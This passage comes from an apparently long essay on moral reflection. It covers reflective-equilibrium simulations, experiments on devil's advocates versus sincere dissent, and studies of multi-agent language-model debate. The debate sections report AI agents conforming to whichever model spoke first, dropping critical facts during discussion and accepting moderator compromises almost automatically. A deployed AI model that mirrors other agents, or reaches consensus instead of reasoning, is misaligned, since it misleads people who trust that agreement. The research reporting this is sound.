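| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% | 23% |

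The starting figures differ because each row includes only pairs in which both reflectors reached a full equilibrium. Reflectors agreed least when they gave a lot of weight to faithfulness and little to systematicity. Freivogel thinks systematicity increases agreement because few theories are both simple and wide in scope. That explains the agreement, but it does not show that the shared view is correct, unless there is some reason to expect morality to be simple.

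Freivogel also took 30 sets of arguments and tried all 2,186 possible starts on each. In a typical set, about 870 starts reached a full equilibrium, and these led to only 22 different sets of commitments. In this model, then, there are far fewer endpoints than starts, though critics had worried that there might be as many. Even so, in all 30 sets, every sentence was part of some full equilibrium and its negation was part of another. Someone who could choose her start freely could therefore justify either answer to any single question.

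Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found even less agreement with a different model. Their reflectors consider cases one at a time. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, and a principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how far other cases may differ from the central one and still fall under the principle. When an intuition about a case conflicts with the principle, the reflector can suppress the intuition, change the central case or the tolerance, or postpone the case. With only five features, there are 128 possible equilibria, not counting the trivial ones in which the reflector accepts or rejects everything.

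Baumgaertner and Lassiter put ten reflectors in each community and let each of them reflect alone. When the ten began with different principles, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. When they all began with the same principle, they still drifted apart, and they drifted further when they had intuitions about more of the cases, because each conflict forced another choice. They came close to sharing one equilibrium only when they had the same starting principle, habits for resolving conflicts, ranking of which features mattered most, number of intuitions and order of cases. As Baumgaertner and Lassiter say, real people are very unlikely to share all of this.

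Their model probably exaggerates the problem. The reflectors may never reopen a case they have judged, so an early choice constrains every later one. Baumgaertner and Lassiter adopted this rule to ensure that each reflector reaches an equilibrium, but it also makes the order of cases matter more than it would for someone who can change her mind. The reflectors also cannot talk to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that communication would help a good deal. Still, the result suggests an easy test for a person working alone. She can shuffle the cases, go through them again, and see whether she arrives at the same principle.

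### Can a person really start again?

A computer can wipe a simulated reflector's memory between runs, but a person remembers her first conclusion and may spend the second run defending it. Psychologists have tried to prevent this by giving people a specific instruction for the second attempt.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, asked supporters and opponents of capital punishment to read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. They told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible. These participants still thought better of the study that supported their side, and they became more convinced of their original view. The researchers told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction, and this instruction corrected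 the bias.

The experiment is useful here because we can detect a double standard without knowing whether capital punishment is right. But the participants judged evidence about deterrence. Someone who learns to read that evidence fairly may still believe that murderers deserve to die, and the experiment did not test whether considering the opposite would make her reconsider that belief.

In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) tested a method they call dialectical bootstrapping. They asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, then to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again on that basis. The average of the two estimates was more accurate than the first alone. People who estimated twice without this instruction gained very little from averaging. Averaging one's estimate with another person's helped more than either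 method.

Averaging guesses about a date helps because the date has a right answer and errors in opposite directions cancel. But nobody can average the principle that promises always bind with the principle that they bind only when nothing more urgent comes up. It may still be true of moral reflection that a second attempt helps when the person deliberately starts from different considerations, though less than a second person would.

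### Are repeated AI runs separate starts?

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a user can put the same moral question to it a hundred times and get a hundred courses of reflection. These runs are independent in the sense that none affects another, but they all come from one model with one training history. They show how widely that model's answers range. If training has left the model unable to reach the best view, all hundred runs will miss it, just as the slave owner's three runs did.

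Using different models helps only if they differ in the relevant way. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests of the kind users make, each with many good answers. They found that a given model tends to repeat itself and that different models tend to give similar answers. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver.

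*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on questions with known answers. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar mistakes. The more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this overlap may be due to wrong answers that would tempt anyone, rather than to shared training data. Either way, a user who treats five models as five independent starting points will be too confident.

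The open-ended requests are closer to moral questions, because neither has an answer key. However, a metaphor is not a conclusion reached through long reasoning, and similar first answers might lead to different conclusions, or different first answers to similar ones. Newer models have also replaced the ones in both studies, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

Users can try to create variety by telling each run to begin from different moral commitments. But a model told to start as a utilitarian may just play a utilitarian to the end. Users can check for this by looking at whether the runs ever move away from their starting points. If they never do, their endpoints only repeat the instructions, and comparing them can't show where reflection leads.

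### When the endpoints differ

If someone chooses her starting points carefully and still reaches different conclusions from them, some of her lines of reflection may contain a mistake by her own standards, such as a missed argument or a false factual belief. She can look for it with Scanlon's method of tracing them back to where they diverged. Freivogel similarly thinks that people who reach drastically different views should doubt whether they are all really in equilibrium, and should revise further in light of one another's views.

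The other possibility is that her values are under-defined and no run went wrong. In Freivogel's simulations, 23% of the starts that reached a full equilibrium could reach more than one. The commitments, arguments and weights were identical, and the results differed only because ties between options were broken at random, so none of these endpoints is a mistake by the reflector's own standard. For a person, the cause may be that her original idea is loose enough to fit more than one conclusion. Someone who wants to do good impartially might conclude in one run that the world is better if it contains more happy people, and in another that what matters is helping the people who will exist anyway.

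When someone reflects from two starting points and reaches conflicting conclusions, a realist will say that at least one of them is false, however carefully she reached it. An anti-realist can accept that both are sound, but cannot easily be sure, because one more argument might still favor one over the other. Under-defined values are therefore hard to distinguish from unfinished reflection. The best evidence that her values are under-defined is that both conclusions survive repeated challenges.

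Often both views recommend the same action, and she can leave the matter there. If they don't, she can commit to one, give each some weight in her decisions, or leave the question open. None of these is a mistake if she understands what she is doing. But she would be making a mistake if she kept starting again only because she assumed a future run would reveal the answer, and would have made up her mind long ago had she known there might not be one.

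## Does appointed dissent keep a group from settling too early?

A person who reflects alone has to think of her own objections, but a group can appoint someone to raise them. The Catholic Church did so in 1587, when Pope Sixtus V set up the office of promoter of the faith. The promoter, a canon lawyer, argued against each candidate for sainthood. He looked for flaws in the candidate's character and gaps in the evidence, and he might argue that the miracles were fraudulent. People came to call him the devil's advocate, and they called the official who argued for the candidate God's advocate. Today, a devil's advocate is anyone a group appoints to argue against the view it favours.

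In 1983, Pope John Paul II reduced the promoter's power and changed his role, though the office still exists. He then canonised more than 480 people, far more than any pope before him. This increase doesn't show that the promoter had been keeping unworthy candidates out, because the same reform streamlined the whole procedure and required fewer miracles, so the number of saints would probably have risen even with the old promoter in place. We also can't tell from the number whether the additional saints deserved canonisation. And a promoter who defeated very few candidates might still have been useful, because bishops would not have put forward people they expected him to expose. Measuring what the office achieved would require knowing who was really a saint, and the Church has no way to find that out except by the procedure itself.

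### Groupthink and the early experiments

The psychologist Irving Janis made the best-known modern case for a devil's advocate. In the 1970s, he studied foreign-policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion and blamed many of them on groupthink, in which members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop examining the alternatives. Members with doubts keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence for consent. If the group appoints someone to object, nobody can treat the objection as disloyalty, and the group hears at least one argument against its plan before adopting it. Sacramento State's teaching slide *Solving Groupthink* still lists a devil's advocate first among its remedies.

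Janis chose cases whose outcomes he already knew. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) point out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that most later research on groupthink has a similar weakness, because it relies on ratings made after the event. Someone who believes that bad decisions come from groups without dissent may remember less dissent in a group that decided badly.

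Experiments avoid this problem. In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy in business decisions with consensus, in which members talk until they agree, and dialectical inquiry, in which the critics also have to propose a rival plan. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (1989), Schweiger and Sandberg note that groups using either form of criticism had made better decisions than consensus groups. With new data, they showed that these groups also produced better recommendations and assumptions than their own members did on average. They took this to mean that criticism helps a group use the abilities it already has.

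Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the available experiments as evidence that both techniques improve group decisions. But they caution that both techniques also give the discussion a structure, so groups may have done better because they worked through the problem in an orderly way rather than because anyone disagreed.

### Does it matter whether the dissenter means it?

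Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, had long doubted that acting the part of a dissenter would be enough. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, participants in groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands ranging from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Every participant favoured less than $150,000. The experimenters wrote all the messages that appeared to come from the other three people. In some groups, all three agreed with the participant. In others, one of them argued for a high sum, either as his own opinion or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. He used the same arguments in both cases.

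Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter did more thinking of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position than those who had faced the sincere dissenter. Nemeth concludes that a devil's advocate seems to do the opposite of what people want. Her reported results support a weaker conclusion. On this measure, she compares the advocate with the sincere dissenter and not with the groups that heard no dissent, so an advocate may still be better than no dissenter at all.

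In the second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tried to make the devil's advocate more convincing. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and the participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Some groups heard a sincere dissenter. The rest heard a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, known to oppose the position he argued, or known to match it. The last kind of advocate held the same opinion as the sincere dissenter and used the same words. The only difference was that he had been asked to play the part. Yet only sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. The three kinds of advocate did not differ on any measure.

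Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a role, because they cannot hope to change that person's mind. O'Connor and Nemeth (2019), in *Better Than Individuals?*, draw the same conclusion from a wider review, but this is not an independent check, since Nemeth ran the original experiments. Counting solutions is also a limited measure, because someone can list many and then choose a poor one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues ask whether more creative solutions are necessarily better ones.

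*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) offers some independent support. The study put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups, all three members favoured the same option, and in others they split two to one. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The paper reports that real disagreement did more than the advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that favoured their preferred option.

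Real and appointed dissent may also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied people's tendency to keep investing in a losing option. Groups of three divided money between two alternatives over several decisions, and this tendency fell in groups whose members really disagreed and also used a devil's advocate. The formal role may have made members discuss a disagreement they might otherwise have settled quickly by compromise.

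### Reaching an answer that nobody favoured

None of the experiments so far shows that a group with a dissenter is more likely to find the right answer. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested this with a hidden profile, a task in which members can identify the best option only by pooling what each of them alone knows. Groups are bad at such tasks. When Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced them in 1985, 83% of groups chose the best option if every member had all the information, but only 18% did if the information was divided among the members.

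In the 2006 experiment, groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while the other three each had four good points and six bad ones. But each student saw only part of this information. In that part, C had three good points and three bad ones, and each rival had four good points and two bad ones, so most students preferred one of the rivals. The experimenters asked for these preferences first and then used them to form the groups.

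| Before the discussion | Groups | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All three favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody favoured C | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one favoured C | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| All three had the complete file | 19 | 19 (100%) |

The second row is the most relevant to settling too early. Members of these groups began with different wrong choices, yet about a quarter of the groups chose the right candidate, whom none of their members had favoured at first. Standard models of group choice rule this out because they assume that a group picks something at least one member already wants. The evidence for this effect is not very strong. If disagreement made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 7% and 26% would still appear by chance about 4% of the time. In 1985, Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement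 (12% of divided groups succeeded, against 24% of united ones), although a later recount suggested that at most 15 of their 57 groups had the intended preferences. Even in 2006, nearly three-quarters of the groups in the second row chose wrongly.

A role-played objection can help with hidden profiles too. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely. This does not contradict Nemeth, who mainly compared a devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter. Together, the experiments suggest that role-played dissent can be better than none, though sincere dissent is usually better still. Waddell and colleagues warn that the benefit of a devil's advocate may shrink when the best option is harder to see.

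### How dissent changes a discussion

The pilot experiment shows most clearly how disagreement brings out new information. People in a discussion mention what everyone already knows more often than what only one of them knows, because more people can mention it. They also tend to repeat facts that support their own preference. When they all agree, they have little reason to go further. Members of one united group in the experiment stated their preferences and chose without exchanging any facts. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, against 15 for united groups, and brought up 71% of the available facts, against 54%. Their members learned nearly twice as many new facts from one another. In several other hidden-profile studies, though, groups that merely discussed more did not decide better. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think a group must also become less biased about which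 facts it repeats.

Dissent can also make it easier for other members to disagree. In Behavioral Scientist's interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that one challenger frees others to think for themselves even if the challenger is wrong. Suppose three of a committee's five members privately doubt its policy on organ donation, but each thinks she is the only one and won't speak until somebody else does. A devil's advocate may help less here than someone who sincerely disagrees, because each member can still believe that nobody else really objects.

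The third effect is a deeper search. Someone who meets a sincere dissenter has to work out why a reasonable person disagrees with her. According to Nemeth's *Minority Influence Theory*, this leads people to look for more information and consider more options, including ones that neither side proposed. Confidence played an important part in the experiment with managers, probably because people who are less sure of their view want to hear evidence on both sides, and a colleague who is only acting gives them little reason to doubt it.

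### How appointed dissent fails

A group that has listened to its devil's advocate may think it has considered the objections. If its members spent that time thinking of replies, as Nemeth's participants seem to have done, they may become surer of their view without having seriously considered changing it. Aristotle did much the same on his own with the objections to natural slavery. A procedure that only requires a group to hear objections would not detect this failure to reconsider.

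A sincere dissenter is harder to dismiss as an actor, but she suffers more for speaking up. Ethan Burris, a management researcher at the University of Texas, found in a laboratory experiment that leaders often react badly when someone questions their preferred plan. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013), which reports the experiment, adds that teams often discount a challenger even when she points to a better course. A formal role should protect a dissenter, as Janis hoped, but it does not do so completely. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), which tests AI as a devil's advocate, summarises earlier research in which playing that role could threaten a person's acceptance by the group.

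Appointed dissent can also strain the group. In the experiment by Waddell and colleagues, groups with an advocate chose better but had more personal conflict, which the researchers thought might make the decision harder to carry out. Evidence from real organisations is more discouraging. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 78 articles, looked at disagreement among top managers about strategy and rejected the idea that it leads to good organisational outcomes. Reverse causation may explain part of this, since managers of a failing firm have more to disagree about. But managers also have to carry out a strategy together, while students choosing an imaginary pilot don't have to act on their choice.

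### Rules for a human dissenter

The best-supported rule is to look for someone who actually disagrees before appointing someone to argue the other side. A committee can do this by asking its members to write down their views before anyone speaks, as the pilot experiment did. If members fear the consequences of disagreeing, they can answer anonymously. *Improving deliberation* (Collins) describes the Delphi method, in which people first give their opinions anonymously and independently, then see everyone's opinions before the next round. A questionnaire that measures how disposed people are to dissent might also help, though someone who likes to disagree in general may not disagree about the question at hand. *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?* (McIntyre, Hales and Moon, 2026) presents a 26-item measure of this kind, developed in four studies with 1,481 participants in total.

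Once the committee finds someone who believes the dissenting view, it should let her argue in her own name. Nemeth's second experiment suggests that making her the official devil's advocate could lose much of the benefit of her dissent. If nobody on the committee disagrees, it can invite an outsider who does. When the Church was considering Mother Teresa for beatification, the step before sainthood, it heard from the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud. The Church decided his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects he improved its scrutiny anyway, but nobody can check this.

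If the committee can't find anyone who holds the opposing view, it can appoint a member to argue for it and rotate the role. Rotation spreads the social penalty for dissenting and stops members from dismissing every objection as what one particular colleague always says. The experiments described here did not compare rotating advocates with permanent ones, so the case for rotation rests only on their findings about discounted objections and social penalties. One drawback is that a member who takes the role for a single meeting has less time to master the opposing case than a permanent advocate would.

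Requiring a written answer to each objection is meant to stop the group from listening politely and moving on. *Group-level integrative complexity*, by Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues, reports the closest test, a laboratory experiment with 12 groups of four students in each of four conditions. Dissent led groups to distinguish more perspectives, and summarising the discussion step by step helped them connect those perspectives. But the experiment was small, and it tested summaries rather than written answers to objections. Members could even become attached to their written answers and less willing to change their minds. Letting the dissenter decide whether the answer addresses what she meant is a sensible precaution, though it is also untested.

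The last rule is to let the dissenter delay a decision but not veto it. She might be able to postpone it by one meeting and require the group to look at a particular piece of evidence in the meantime. Without the power to delay, she can be outvoted before the majority has thought about her argument, but a veto would let one stubborn member keep a bad policy in place forever. No experiment described here compared the two powers. In the pilot experiment, every group had to be unanimous, so each dissenter had a veto, and part of the benefit may have come from that. The vetoes did little harm, since only five groups needed a reminder after 45 minutes that it was time to decide. But those students had no stake in the answer, and people may hold out much longer on a moral question.

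### When nobody can score the answer

Some moral questions contain a hidden profile. Suppose a hospital ethics committee must decide whether to keep treating a man who can no longer speak. The doctor knows his chances, the nurse has noticed that he is calmer when his wife is there, and the social worker knows what he once said about being kept alive by machines. If they all agree at the start, they may never share these facts, and a dissenter could get them to. The evidence on new information should apply fairly well to this part of their task.

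This result carries over less well to how the committee weighs the facts once its members have shared them. For the pilot experiment, the researchers picked facts that students had rated as clearly good or clearly bad and about equally important, so a group that pooled them could almost identify candidate C by counting. The committee may know everything relevant about the patient and still disagree about how much his past wishes should count against his present comfort. Its members may even disagree about whether a given fact is a reason to continue treatment or to stop. Red teams, which are teams assigned to attack a group's plan, face a similar limit. Collins finds some evidence for them in mock trials and war games, where one side can win, but little general evidence that they improve group decisions.

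The students in the pilot experiment also knew there was a correct answer and that they might win a music voucher for finding it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues explain that when people treat a question as a matter of judgement, the best prediction is usually that the majority will get its way. A lone dissenter on a moral question may therefore lose the vote more often than one who favoured candidate C, even if her dissent makes the others think harder.

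Nemeth's injury case is closer to a moral question, because no amount of compensation for pain is the correct one. The study also measured whether people considered both sides or only defended their own, which we can measure on moral questions too. An anti-realist can mostly accept this result as it stands. If the members of a group agree that they ought to consider both sides, and they did so only when the dissenter was sincere, then by their own standards they reflected better with a sincere dissenter. But considering both sides does not always improve reasoning. People who reject slavery for good reasons, for example, do not reason better by producing as many thoughts for it as against it.

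A group therefore also has to choose which objections deserve a serious advocate. As with starting points, it will gain more from a view held by people it respects than from one that nobody could defend. But a group may respect too few people. A committee of Athenian slave owners could have asked one of its members to argue, as Alcidamas did, that nature makes no one a slave. He might have argued it well, but his colleagues would have known that he was going to keep his own slaves.

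## Can AI agents supply the dissent?

Unlike the Athenian advocate, an AI agent has no stake in slavery and no colleagues to offend, and it will argue for almost any view for as long as a group will listen. To make use of this, some people have tried letting several AI agents argue with one another and reading the result, while others have tried giving the person who is reflecting an agent to argue with.

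Researchers call an argument among AI agents "multi-agent debate." Each agent is a language model with instructions about its role. It answers a question, reads the other agents' answers and reasons, and then keeps or revises its own answer. The debate usually ends when the agents agree or reach a limit on rounds, so if they agree too easily, they stop too early.

### Debate with and without an answer key

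Much of the early work used mathematical and factual questions. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) credits Yilun Du and colleagues with showing in 2023 that debate made answers to such questions more accurate. *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) cites a later proof that debate brings no expected gain over a simple vote among agents who never talk. The proof treats an agent's belief in the correct answer as a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next step equals its current value. So discussion moves some agents towards the right answer and others away from it, and these movements cancel on average.

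Researchers could discover this because they knew the right answers. On policy questions, where nobody knows them, Sela counts agreement among the agents as a failure, since the point of simulating different values is to see where each leads. This goes too far for moral reflection in general, because a group that still disagreed about whether killing at random is wrong would not have reflected well. Since neither agreement nor disagreement is enough to show success, we have to look at how the agents came to agree. If the verdict depends on who spoke first, or if the agents lost relevant facts during the discussion, we have a reason to distrust it even without knowing the right verdict.

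### Who speaks first

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, ran more than 30,000 debates about 1,000 everyday dilemmas. They took the dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing the posts that divided commenters most. Three models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, debated for up to four rounds about who was to blame. The researchers instructed them to find the correct verdict and not to change a verdict merely to reach consensus.

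When two models answered at the same time and then read each other's answers, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its first verdict. It did so in 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of its debates with Gemini (six out of 1,000). Claude changed its verdict in 28.2% of its debates with GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 had agreed in the first round on 66.1% of the dilemmas, so Claude gave up its first verdict in about five of every six debates that went past that round.

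GPT-4.1 seemed stubborn in these debates, but it was the most conformist of the three models when they spoke in turn. Nearly 90% of its debates with Claude ended in the first round when Claude spoke first, compared with about 40% when GPT-4.1 did. The two models agreed on 66% when they judged independently. Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to the debates to separate these tendencies. Each time an earlier speaker in the same round gave a verdict, the odds that GPT-4.1 would give the same one rose by a factor of 9.2. The factor was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03, or almost no effect, for Claude.

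When all three models responded in turn, they reached consensus on nearly every dilemma, although these were the dilemmas that had most divided human readers. The order affected their verdicts. With GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, more than 70% of the dilemmas ended with the verdict that the writer was not at fault, but this effect disappeared when Claude responded second.

The models came to agree on some of the values behind their verdicts as well as on the verdicts themselves. A separate model identified the values that each explanation appealed to, such as honesty or personal autonomy. In the simultaneous debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, the overlap between the two models' values rose by 30–60%, compared with 6–17% in those that never reached consensus. This measure cannot show whether one model persuaded the other or whether a model that had switched verdicts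 simply copied the reasons that came with the new one.

The order effect also depends on the model. DeepSeek-V3.2, which Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested separately, held to its verdicts about as firmly as GPT-4.1 and did not conform to earlier speakers. They ran each debate only once, so a second run might produce a different verdict on any single dilemma.

### Agreeing on fewer facts

In hidden-profile experiments, people fail to mention what only they know. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a different problem in groups of AI agents, where facts dropped out of the discussion after the agents had stated them.

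The study used 710 Reddit dilemmas on which human judges had disagreed and 1,044 public issues from news articles. For each one, GPT-5 broke the background into short factual statements and marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change the judgement. Each agent then received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. Before the discussion, the agents' statements together contained nearly all the critical facts. After three rounds, between 22% and 72% of those facts were missing from their statements, depending on the model, the topic and who could read whose messages. The agents' positions also became more alike over those rounds.

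Some loss is what we would expect when anyone restates a case briefly. Wan and colleagues checked this by having agents based on GPT-4.1 restate their views three times without reading each other's. On the news issues, these agents lost 19% of the critical facts, while agents in a full discussion lost 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from the discussion. An agent that leaves a fact out of a message may still have taken it into account, and Wan and colleagues accept that any discussion has to condense. But when GPT-5 looked at the facts that survived anywhere in the group, it judged that they would give a misleading picture of the issue in 64.5% of the Reddit dilemmas. (Which facts are critical is itself partly a matter of opinion. Human annotators matched GPT-5's labels about 77% of the time and agreed only moderately with one another.)

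The agents also tended to converge on the answer their model gave without discussion. Although they began with different facts and opposing positions, the final majority matched the model's direct answer in 59–76% of cases. On a yes-or-no question, chance alone would produce a match about half the time, so the tendency is moderate. Still, it suggests that a debate among copies of one model often ends in that model's initial opinion.

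Wan and colleagues also tested groups on easier dilemmas, choosing only those where people agreed on the verdict and a single model with all the facts reached it too. The groups got 19.2% of these wrong. This selection makes the groups look worse relative to the single model, because it excludes cases where they might have corrected its mistakes.

The most important result for appointed dissent is that agents instructed to be stubborn disagreed for longer than the others but lost nearly as many facts. If a committee tells an AI dissenter never to give in, the dissenter may keep voting no while its reasons disappear from the discussion.

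### From 6% to 95%

*Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) shows how strongly the rules of a debate can affect its result. In each debate, a different agent spoke for each of three parties: the person who had to decide, the person most affected, and a third party. The five scenarios included a whistleblower at a drug company and an engineer working on self-driving cars.

When the agents debated for three rounds and had to choose from a fixed list of actions, all three agreed in 6% of debates. Allowing them to propose other actions raised the rate to 9%. Cooper and Velásquez then had another model act as moderator and write a compromise, which each agent could accept, accept with modifications, or reject. No agent rejected it, but full consensus fell to 0% because each agent wanted a different modification. In the last version, the moderator merged the requested modifications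 into a single proposal, which the agents could only accept or reject. Full consensus rose to 95.1%.

That figure is 78 out of the 82 debates that produced a compromise to vote on. Cooper and Velásquez ran 100 debates in all, so 78% of them ended in full consensus.

Two things changed between the version with no consensus and the version with 95%. The proposal became more acceptable to the agents, since it addressed 2.98 of their three requests on average. The agents also lost the option of accepting with modifications, so an agent that still wanted a change had to approve the proposal or block it. Cooper and Velásquez take acceptance as a sign that the agents revised their positions once the moderator had met their objections. That may be part of the explanation, and it is reasonable to accept a proposal once it meets your objection. But they did not test the merged proposal with the option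 to accept with modifications, so we cannot tell how much of the rise came from better proposals and how much from removing that option. A moderator can also "address" incompatible requests with vague wording, which a vote would not reveal.

Consensus that comes this easily is poor evidence for whatever the agents agree on. Suppose half of all merged proposals deserve acceptance and the agents accept all of those. To accept 95% overall, they must also accept 90% of the rest. Their agreement then raises the probability that a proposal deserves acceptance from 50% to just under 53%. Other starting assumptions don't help much, because a verdict given 95% of the time can multiply the probability of anything by at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

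Of 246 individual votes, four were rejections. All four came from agents speaking for the affected person or the third party, in debates where meeting one party's request harmed another's interests. Because rejections are rare, someone using such a system would learn more from reading those four objections than from the consensus rate. Cooper and Velásquez caution that "procedural multi-stakeholder convergence is not stakeholder consent", and no actual whistleblower or pedestrian voted in these debates.

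### A different model for each value

If agents agree because they are copies of one model, using several models is an obvious remedy. Sela tested this with simulated policy debates, 60 on child welfare and 60 on housing. In each debate, three agents argued for one option each. Seven evaluators, each assigned a value such as security or simplicity, then read the debate and ranked the options without seeing one another's rankings. In some runs all the agents used the same model, and in others each evaluator used a different one.

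Mixing the models spread out the votes. Sela's measure of how far first choices concentrate on one option fell from 70.9% to 46.1% for child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% for housing. That means the most popular option went from about 5.6 supporters out of seven to 4.5 on child welfare, and from 4.5 to 3.4 on housing. The winner on housing also changed. Single-model groups chose public housing in 23 of 25 runs, while mixed groups chose rent control 15 times, public housing 12 times and deregulation three times, with five ties. Someone who repeated only the single-model debate would have seen the same answer almost every time and might have mistaken it for a well-tested conclusion.

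A wider spread of votes is not necessarily better. Seven evaluators choosing at random among three options would score about 29% on this measure, so the mixed groups' votes on housing were spread more evenly than random votes would be. They were not random, because each value tended to lead to the same option from run to run. But the variety may reflect the models more than the values. Three evaluators were assigned the same value, security, but behaved quite differently. Sela had a larger model score how faithfully each evaluator reasoned from its value. By that test, both sides were trustworthy in only about half of the expected conflicts between values. Sela also used just one model for all the uniform groups, and groups using another model might have shown less agreement.

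Weighting the votes by faithfulness score reduced the concentration a little further on child welfare. On housing, it raised the concentration from 22.9% to 26.6%, because the two values that the evaluators argued most faithfully both favoured deregulation. A group that gives more weight to its best reasoners may hear less from the people who disagree with them.

Sela's failed designs are more useful to anyone planning an AI dissenter. In one, the evaluators could reconsider after reading all the others' critiques, and many switched to whichever option nobody had criticised. In the next, each evaluator read only the critique from the evaluator whose values most opposed its own, and evaluators still abandoned their positions. Sela then asked evaluators to check their own reasoning for consistency with their assigned values, and in ten test runs none changed its vote. Across these designs,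 evaluators either held their positions completely or gave them up completely, and never weighed an objection and rejected it. Sela thinks this is typical of small models like the ones tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters and ran on a home computer.

Other experiments suggest that mixing models does little once the agents start reading one another's answers. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, three models from different companies still reached consensus nearly every time they spoke in turn. On the news issues, Wan and colleagues' mixed group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the critical facts after three rounds, compared with 36% for a group of three GPT models. But in fully connected single-model groups, GPT-4.1 kept 32%, Gemini 65% and Qwen 72%. The mixed group did roughly as well as the average of those three results, so its advantage may have come from including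 two models that drop fewer facts rather than from variety. Sela's evaluators did keep their variety, but they never saw one another's votes.

### Making agents label and record their objections

Prakash tried to protect disagreement with stricter rules of discussion, in a protocol called Deliberative Collective Intelligence (DCI). It has four agents. The Framer defines the problem, the Explorer suggests options, the Challenger attacks them and the Integrator combines the results. Each agent has to label what it is doing as one of 14 moves, which include proposing, challenging and revising its own view. A shared document lists unresolved tensions so that they do not get lost in the transcript. Every session ends with a decision, the remaining objections, a minority report and the conditions for reopening the question.

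Prakash compared DCI with four simpler methods on 45 tasks, running them all on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One method used a single agent. In voting, four agents answered separately and a judge picked the best answer. In self-consistency, one model produced several lines of reasoning and selected from them. In free debate, four agents talked without rules. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 10 for qualities such as completeness and reasoning. The last column shows tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, which largely determine the cost.

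| Method | All tasks | Hidden profiles | Disagreement-heavy | Policy | Routine | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI | 8.24 | 9.56 | 8.15 | 8.55 | 5.39 | 237,565 |
| Single agent | 8.84 | 9.25 | 8.87 | 8.82 | 7.88 | 3,809 |
| Voting | 8.78 | 9.30 | 8.68 | 8.26 | 8.86 | 31,987 |
| Self-consistency | 8.65 | 9.08 | 7.83 | 8.97 | 8.96 | 21,249 |
| Free debate | 7.75 | 9.03 | 8.24 | 8.03 | 8.58 | 9,458 |

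If several agents are going to discuss a question, rules for the discussion help. On the non-routine tasks, DCI, which sets such rules, scored 0.95 points higher than free debate, a statistically significant difference. But it did worse overall than a single agent and used about 62 times as many tokens. It beat the single agent only on hidden-profile tasks, of which there were just five. The disagreement-heavy tasks, on which informed people would defend different answers, are probably the closest to moral questions. On those, DCI scored below the single agent and slightly below free debate.

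DCI's protocol requires a minority report, and DCI produced one in 98% of sessions, while the other methods never did. The single agent listed more risks than DCI (10.5 per task against 4.3) and nearly twice as many objections. When Prakash removed the special roles, including the Challenger, quality did not fall measurably. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that appointing a challenger helped. Prakash also warns that even an agent with that job may soften its objections from round to round.

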